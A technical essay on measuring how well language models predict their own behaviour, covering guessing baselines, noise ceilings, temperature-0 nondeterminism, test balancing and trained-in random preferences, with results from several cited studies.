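A more general solution is to apply the same shuffle to the predictions from all t prompts, record the best of the t scores, and repeat this thousands of times. These scores reflect both uneven answers and similarity between prompts. Ten wordings of one question tend to produce much the same predictions, so they give fewer chances of a lucky score than ten independent guessers would, and the formula then sets the level too high. Yauney and Mimno mention this dependence as an open difficulty for significance tests.

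Selection also matters beyond wording, for example in choosing which behaviour property to feature or which model to call the best. If all 18 models on Zeng and colleagues' leaderboard were equally skilled, the top one would still score about 1.8 standard errors above its true skill.

Choosing on one set of questions and scoring on another avoids the problem. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompt settings on development data, wrote down 13 predictions, and then scored the final test once. Nine predictions held, one held in part and three failed. They also estimated that, for the six smaller models, picking the better setting for each model and evaluation after seeing the results would have raised the correlation for direct self-reports by an average of 0.07, which is more than the average correlation itself (+0.06).

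### What a perfect predictor would score

For a given baseline, a 3-point margin is a larger share of the possible improvement if a perfect predictor would score 65% than if it would score 100%. When a model's behaviour is partly random, even a perfect predictor will make mistakes. The model that names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10% gives an answer with "a" as its second letter 70% of the time. Someone who knew these percentages exactly could do no better than to predict "a" every time, so the noise ceiling for this prompt is 70%.

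Each prompt's most common answer makes up some share of the model's answers to that prompt, and the ceiling for a whole test is the average of those shares. The baseline guesses the same answer for every prompt, so it falls below the ceiling when the most common answer varies between prompts. Suppose that on half the prompts the second letter is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, and on the other half the reverse. Always guessing "a" scores 50%, but a perfect predictor scores 70%. If the test contained only the first kind of prompt, the baseline would also be 70%, and no predictor could beat it except by luck.

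Experimenters can estimate the ceiling by running each prompt many times, as Binder and colleagues did when they compared predicted and actual probabilities. With 20 runs per prompt, the share of the most common answer is about right if the true split is 70/30, but too high if it is 50/50, where it averages 59%. As with the baseline, experimenters can remove this inflation by finding the most common answer in half of the runs and measuring its share in the other half.

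If each prompt is run only twice, the share of prompts on which the two runs agree gives a range for the ceiling, the best possible score. The ceiling is at least the agreement rate and at most its square root. For a 70/30 split, two runs agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so the upper bound is 76%. A model can score higher than its rate of agreement with itself. In this example, it would score 70% by naming its most likely reply, compared with 58% by privately drawing one reply as its prediction.

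Measuring the behaviour more carefully raises the ceiling. If the experimenter runs the prompt five times and treats the majority answer as the truth, a perfect predictor of the 70/30 model will be right 84% of the time instead of 70%. The baseline has to be scored against the same majority answers, since its accuracy may rise too.

Blandfort and Pawar need a different kind of ceiling because they score correlations between predicted and measured rates. They measured each rate from a limited number of runs, so even a perfect prediction of the true rates would not correlate perfectly with the measured ones. For each model and evaluation, they simulated 300 pairs of repeat measurements from the measured rates and sample sizes. The average correlation within pairs is the reliability. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, because both members of a pair contain noise while a perfect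 prediction contains none. For example, a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8.

They dropped cases with a reliability below 0.5, where noise outweighs real differences between situations. Of 108 combinations of model and evaluation, six failed this test and nine more had no variation to predict because the model never misbehaved. GPT-5.5, for instance, did nothing harmful in any of the 24 extreme scenarios.

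Their ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because the simulation starts from measured rates that already contain noise. In the worst case, where every situation has the same true rate and the measured rates differ only by luck, the simulation would treat those differences as real and give a reliability of about 0.5 instead of 0. The cut-off at 0.5 is therefore more important than it looks. At higher values the error is modest. A simulated reliability of 0.8 corresponds to a true one of about 0.75, which lowers the ceiling from 0.89 to 0.87.

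Dividing each correlation by its ceiling shows how much of the predictable pattern a method captures. The median ratio was 0.27 for self-predictions by models that saw the exact test questions and 0.69 for predictions from the average behaviour of other models. The ceilings left room for much higher scores, so noise in the measured behaviour explains little of the models' poor self-predictions. Individual correlations are still uncertain because, with the seven situations of an airline evaluation, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

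### Outputs that change at temperature 0

Many experimenters set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks its most likely next word. Each prompt should then have one answer, making the ceiling on accuracy 100%. In practice the ceiling is often lower, because commercial services don't always return the same output even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the lab sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies.

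The lab attributes this mainly to changing load on the servers, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). A service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different result. When two words are nearly tied for most likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too.

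*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these small shifts and found them negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a problem for self-prediction because the prompts that reveal most about an individual model, such as naming the next animal, are more likely to produce near ties than exam questions the model reliably gets right.

The amount of variation between identical runs differs by model. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness tests for medical AI agents, found that at temperature 0 this variation disappeared for three of four models run on local machines. A small amount remained for the fourth (0.027) and for a model on a commercial service (0.023). *M-GATE* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy can change by a few points between repeated runs, especially for models that reason at length, because early differences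 can grow over a longer text.

Word position should matter for the same reason. Naphade and colleagues have a model predict the first, second or third word of its reply at temperature 0. A change in the first word will often change the next two, so the ceiling is probably lower for the third word than for the first. A drop in accuracy between them could therefore be due to the lower ceiling rather than to a weaker ability to predict later words.

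Even slight instability in a model's answers matters when the baseline is high. If two identical runs disagree on 5% of questions, the ceiling on self-prediction accuracy is between 95% and 97.5%. The largest possible margin over a 90% baseline is then between 5 and 7.5 points, instead of 10. In the online discussion of their work, Binder and colleagues said that they had tried to allow for unstable outputs at temperature 0 by sampling repeatedly, but that the instability still limits how accurate self-prediction can be.

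Researchers who run a model on their own machines can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies once it used software whose calculations don't depend on batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with its version. Customers of a commercial service can't install such software, so they have to measure the variation instead.

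A stable output isn't always a better measure of behaviour. At temperature 0, a model that is 51% likely to say yes counts as always saying yes. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this may only move the noise from within questions to between them. In an example that *GYROval* cites, the variance rises from 1/12, for a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, to 1/4, for the same number rounded to 0 or 1. For self-prediction, temperature 0 raises the highest accuracy a model can reach, but it tests whether the model can predict which answer is slightly more likely rather than what it tends to do.

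### The margin as a share of the available room

With a model's accuracy a, a baseline b and a ceiling c, the share of the available room that the model has used is

(a − b) / (c − b)

The share is 0 for a predictor that only matches the baseline and 1 for one that reaches the ceiling. When the behaviour has no randomness, the share equals the skill ratio, (a − b) / (1 − b). For the model that scores 63% against a baseline of 60%, the share is 7.5% if the ceiling is 100% and 20% if the ceiling is 75%. The uncertainty grows in the same proportion, so with a ceiling of 75%, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 0 to 41%.

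The table applies this to real results from Blandfort and Pawar, who tried to train models to predict single replies. It includes two models, Gemma and DeepSeek, that were already well above the most-common-answer baseline before training. The last column uses an illustrative ceiling of 90%, because the correct answers came from sampling the models' replies and the true ceiling may have been below 100%.

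| Model | Baseline | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Share of room before, ceiling 100% | Share of room after, ceiling 100% | Share of room after, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% | 5% | 54% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% | −15% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% | 23% | 42% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 39% | 54% | 64% |

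Llama has the highest accuracy after training, but it achieves practically the same share of the largest possible margin over the baseline as DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's answers were harder to guess. These shares use one baseline per model, so they would change if training had made the answers more or less evenly distributed.

The share becomes unreliable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. If the ceiling in the first example were 62%, only two points above the baseline, a score of 63% would amount to 150% of the room, which could only result from luck or a poor estimate of the ceiling. With so little room, 500 questions couldn't reliably distinguish a perfect predictor from a fixed guess. An experimenter in that position should report the gains, the losses, the baseline and the ceiling, and leave out the share.

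## Can the test be designed so that guessing does badly?

With a baseline of 95%, even a perfect predictor can beat the fixed guess by only five percentage points. Experimenters can widen this margin by choosing the test items differently, or by changing the model so that its answers are harder to guess. Each method works against a particular kind of guesser, and most also change what the score means.

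### Balancing the answers

The simplest method is to make every answer equally common. In the earlier example of a thousand prompt edits, 50 changed the model's answer. If the experimenter keeps those 50 and a random 50 of the other 950, always predicting "no change" scores 50%. The model in that example would score about 76% on this test.

Discarding 900 items loses little precision here. The standard error of the 76% is about 3.9 points. It would be 3.5 points if the experimenter instead kept all thousand items and gave the two answers equal total weight, which is the same as reporting balanced accuracy. The 50 changed answers limit the precision either way, so finding more edits that change the answer helps more. Discarding becomes less practical when there are several possible answers. A thousand items split 70/20/10 leave only 300 after balancing, and a property such as the third word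 of a reply has far too many possible answers to balance.

Accuracy on a balanced set doesn't show how reliable a model's predictions are in ordinary use. When this model predicts "change", it is right 89% of the time on the balanced set but only 30% of the time on the original thousand edits, because they contain 19 times as many chances for a false alarm.

Balancing can also underrate a model that estimates its own base rate accurately. Suppose a model correctly estimates that edits of one kind have a 30% chance of changing its answer and all others have a 2.2% chance. In ordinary use, its yes/no predictions are most accurate if it always predicts "no change", but this scores only 50% on the balanced set. In that set, 89% of edits of the first kind change the answer, so the same estimates ought to produce a good score. The experimenter should either tell the model how common each answer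 is in the test or ask it for probabilities and check whether they are higher for edits that do change its answer.

A balanced test can still be easy for someone who reads the questions. If half the requests are harmful and the model refuses those, always predicting "refusal" scores 50%, but anyone who can recognize a harmful request will score close to 100%. As the example of loops and refusals showed, a test can be balanced overall but not within each type of question, so the experimenter has to balance the answers within each type.

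Balancing can still show how much of a score came from the common answer. When Singh and colleagues compared models with probes, Llama 3 70B and one of the probes looked about equally good at predicting how strongly the model encoded a false answer. On balanced test sets, the model's accuracy fell by 15 points and the probe's by only 4.

Zeng and colleagues balanced their training examples so that a model couldn't get most of its reward by always giving the same answer. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write prompt edits meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it alone, then ran the edits to see whether the answer changed. In the first attempts for Qwen3-8B, too few edits changed the answer on knowledge tests and too many changed it on open-ended tasks. Three rounds of feedback corrected most of this imbalance.

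They then discarded surplus examples, aiming for an even split. Llama-3.1-8B's examples ended up split 42.5% to 57.5%, because there weren't enough distinct examples of the rarer answer and they chose not to duplicate any. Always giving the more common answer would still have been right on 57.5% of them. They didn't balance the evaluation this way. If edits change a model's answer less often in the evaluation than in training, a model that has learned to expect an almost even split will predict too many changes.

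An optional step in the procedure also makes the questions harder to guess. For each edit that reliably changed the answer, the other model writes a very similar edit meant to leave the answer unchanged. For each edit that had no effect, it writes a very similar one meant to change the answer. A predictor that relies on what persuasive edits generally look like should do badly on these pairs. However, each target model needs its own pairs. Very similar edits with opposite effects may also lie close to the point where the target model's answer becomes unstable, which would lower the noise ceiling as well as the baseline.

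### Keeping the items on which models differ

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's results predict another's well. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of questions correctly. Both are right on 70%, both are wrong on 10%, and each alone is right on another 10%. An outsider who predicts that the first model will succeed where the second succeeds and fail where it fails is right 80% of the time.

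If the experimenter keeps only the 20% of questions on which the models differ, that outsider is wrong every time. The answers are balanced too, because the first model is right on half of these questions. This balance depends on the two models being equally accurate. If the first were right on 85% of all the questions and the second on 75%, and they still differed on 20%, always predicting that the first model is right would score 75% on the questions kept.

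Song, Mahowald and Hu chose sentence pairs on this principle. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that other models' activations lack. They gave questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes to predict from the activations whether a given model would answer correctly. A self-probe used that model's own activations, recorded while it processed the question. An outside probe was trained to predict the same results from another model's activations on the same question.

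They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random question the model gets right than to a random question it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probes did slightly better than the outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations also predicted the other models' results well, so those activations may simply represent questions better.

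The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore rescored the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions, because an outside probe could have learned to detect when its own model would succeed and then predict that the other would fail, and vice versa.

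On these questions, the self-probes beat the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they had no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of whether they will recall a fact, while any model that reads a mathematical problem can detect its difficulty. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which is consistent with the advantage coming from memory retrieval.

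The self-probes' advantage over the outside probes is small. In a check that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 on two of the factual datasets, and on the third it was statistically significant for only one of the four models. Judging from the published margins, the self-probes scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on all the factual questions but only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the disagreements, so in some cases they beat the outside probes while scoring no better than chance.

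This can happen because choosing disagreements handicaps the outsider. In the example of the two models, the outsider scored 0%, 50 points below a coin toss. An outside probe has a milder handicap, since anything it has learned about its own model's success tends to lead it to wrong predictions on these questions. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the questions aren't just harder, because difficulty should lower both kinds of probe equally, and the outside probes fell further. But choosing disagreements would make the outside probes fall further anyway.

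Despite this handicap, the gap is evidence that some model-specific information exists, because an outside probe can point in the wrong direction only if it has picked up something specific to its own model. The gap is weaker evidence of how much a model's activations reveal about that model's own results. A study that selects disagreements should report the gap, the score on those disagreements, and the result on all the questions. In this case, using the model's own activations gave almost no benefit across all the questions.

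The null result in mathematics rests mainly on one dataset, MATH, which had at least 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models. The other dataset had only 142 to 216, too few to detect an advantage of two or three hundredths. All these results also concern what a probe can extract from activations. A model asked whether it would answer correctly might not be able to use the same information.

### Changing the behaviour

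Another way to defeat a guesser is to change how the model behaves, so that the guesser's information is out of date. The experimenter does this without training the model on any questions about itself, then checks whether its self-predictions change too.

The main example is a GPT-4o model that Binder and colleagues retrained on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The old behaviour is the baseline because a model that had only memorized facts about itself would keep predicting the old behaviour.

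Only prompts on which behaviour has changed can distinguish a model that remembers its old answers from one that works out its current answer each time. Suppose the behaviour changes on 300 of 1,000 prompts, and a model working purely from memory recalls its old answer correctly half the time. Its predictions match its current answers on none of the 300 changed prompts and on 350 of the 700 unchanged ones, so it seems to predict its current behaviour with 35% accuracy. On the changed prompts alone, its accuracy is 50% for the old behaviour and 0% for the new.

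Counting only the prompts whose answers changed also makes the difference between the two scores larger. In the example, the memorizing model matches the old behaviour on 150 more prompts than the new behaviour, which is a difference of 15 points over all the prompts but 50 points over the changed ones. The published difference of 13.7 points would also be smaller if Binder and colleagues had counted every prompt. The 35.4% cannot be compared with the 49.4% accuracy that GPT-4o had reached on the full test, because the model probably had no strong preference on prompts whose answers change easily.

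On changed prompts, where no prediction can match both the old and the new behaviour, GPT-4o's predictions matched neither about 43% of the time. Of the rest, 62% matched the new behaviour. The effect was stronger when GPT-4o predicted whether its choice would fit a given ethical stance, with 76% of predictions matching the new behaviour and 24% the old. These add up to 100% because there are only two possible answers. When it predicted the third character of its reply, 24.9% of predictions matched the new behaviour and 18.3% the old.

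A fixed guess could also produce a difference like this. Suppose the further training made the model name elephants much more often, raising the share of changed prompts where the second letter is "l" from 5% to 60%. Always guessing "l" would then seem to follow the new behaviour closely. The experimenter should therefore also score the best fixed guess on the changed prompts.

An outsider might also predict some of the changes from the thousand Claude answers. Binder and colleagues argue only that an outsider is unlikely to predict the new behaviour perfectly from them. One could test this by training a second model to predict the old GPT-4o, letting it learn from the same thousand answers, and counting how often its predictions match the new behaviour.

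When a model's behaviour changes, its predictions don't always change to match. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on behavioural records, which accidentally changed the models' behaviour. They call this a fixed-point problem. One model's predictions still fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

### Training in traits that nobody could guess

The changed behaviour in that test came from another chatbot, so it was still fairly ordinary. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used random preferences instead. They invented 100 decisions, each made by a different character. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute they drew a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. He chose whichever condo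 had the higher weighted total.

They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training examples. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated at .84 and .87 with the random weights, so the models had largely learned to choose as intended.

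In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. GPT-4o's reports correlated at .54 with the weights estimated from its choices, and GPT-4o-mini's at .50. Without the training, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at .10 and −.01.

The untrained models are the baseline for common sense. Knowledge of what people usually want in a condo doesn't help predict random weights. GPT-4o's correlation of .10 was slightly above zero, possibly because the training hadn't completely replaced its ordinary preferences. A fixed guess also fails, because one number repeated for every attribute can't correlate with anything. With 500 weights to report, luck is very unlikely to produce a correlation of .5.

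Further training on how to report the weights raised the correlations to .74 and .75. The models trained on the correct weights of 50 characters and were tested on the other 50. One character's weights can't be predicted from another's, such as Thor's for refrigerators from Macbeth's for condos, so the models couldn't have learned the test answers from the training examples. The estimated weights contain some error, so even a perfect report would have scored below 1.

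The training also improved reports for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. But guessing works for these characters, because a model that reports what most people care about when buying cereal, such as price, will often describe its own choices correctly. Another model's reports for the same characters would be a suitable baseline.

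Assigning traits at random keeps a model from guessing them by common sense, but it could still learn them from the training examples. Anyone with Macbeth's 50 choices could estimate his weights by regression, and the model may have done something similar during training. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and that learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to state them. Singh and colleagues call this possibility stored self-knowledge, as opposed to monitoring a decision while making it.

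The model's reports may not even reflect self-knowledge, since the questions are about Macbeth. The model has read 50 of his choices and can describe his taste as it could describe the taste of a character in a novel. A useful check would be whether its reports fit the weights it actually uses better than the weights that generated the training examples. The two sets of weights differ only slightly, so the check would need many decisions, but it would apply the logic of the changed-behaviour test to a trait that nobody could guess.

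### Has training made the model easier to guess?

Training may narrow the range of a model's answers, which would raise the baseline again. Binder and colleagues checked for this by resampling the prompts so that the trained and untrained models' answers were about equally spread out, and their results held.

They measured the spread by entropy, which for answers with shares p₁, p₂, …, pₖ is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

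The entropy of a model's answers is zero when it always gives the same answer and highest when all the answers are equally common. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits.

The model described earlier gave even numbers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, while its self-prediction accuracy rose from 63% to 88%. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the trained model could reach 88% by correctly predicting 870 of its 900 even numbers and 10 of its 100 odd ones. The experimenter could restore the 60/40 split by keeping all 100 prompts with odd answers and a random 150 of those with even answers. The model would then be right on about 145 of the even ones and 10 of the odd ones, or 62% overall, so the 25-point gain would disappear.

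With more than two possible answers, equal entropy doesn't guarantee equal baselines. Two equally common answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and so do four answers with shares of about 81%, 6%, 6% and 6%. Always guessing the most common answer scores 50% in the first case and 81% in the second, so the experimenter still has to calculate the baseline on the resampled prompts.

Matching the spread also doesn't rule out answers that vary but follow a simple rule. If training taught a model to continue every list by repeating its last item, it would name many different animals, and anyone who noticed the rule could predict them all. Binder and colleagues answer this objection with their cross-prediction results, since a capable second model should have learned such a rule too.
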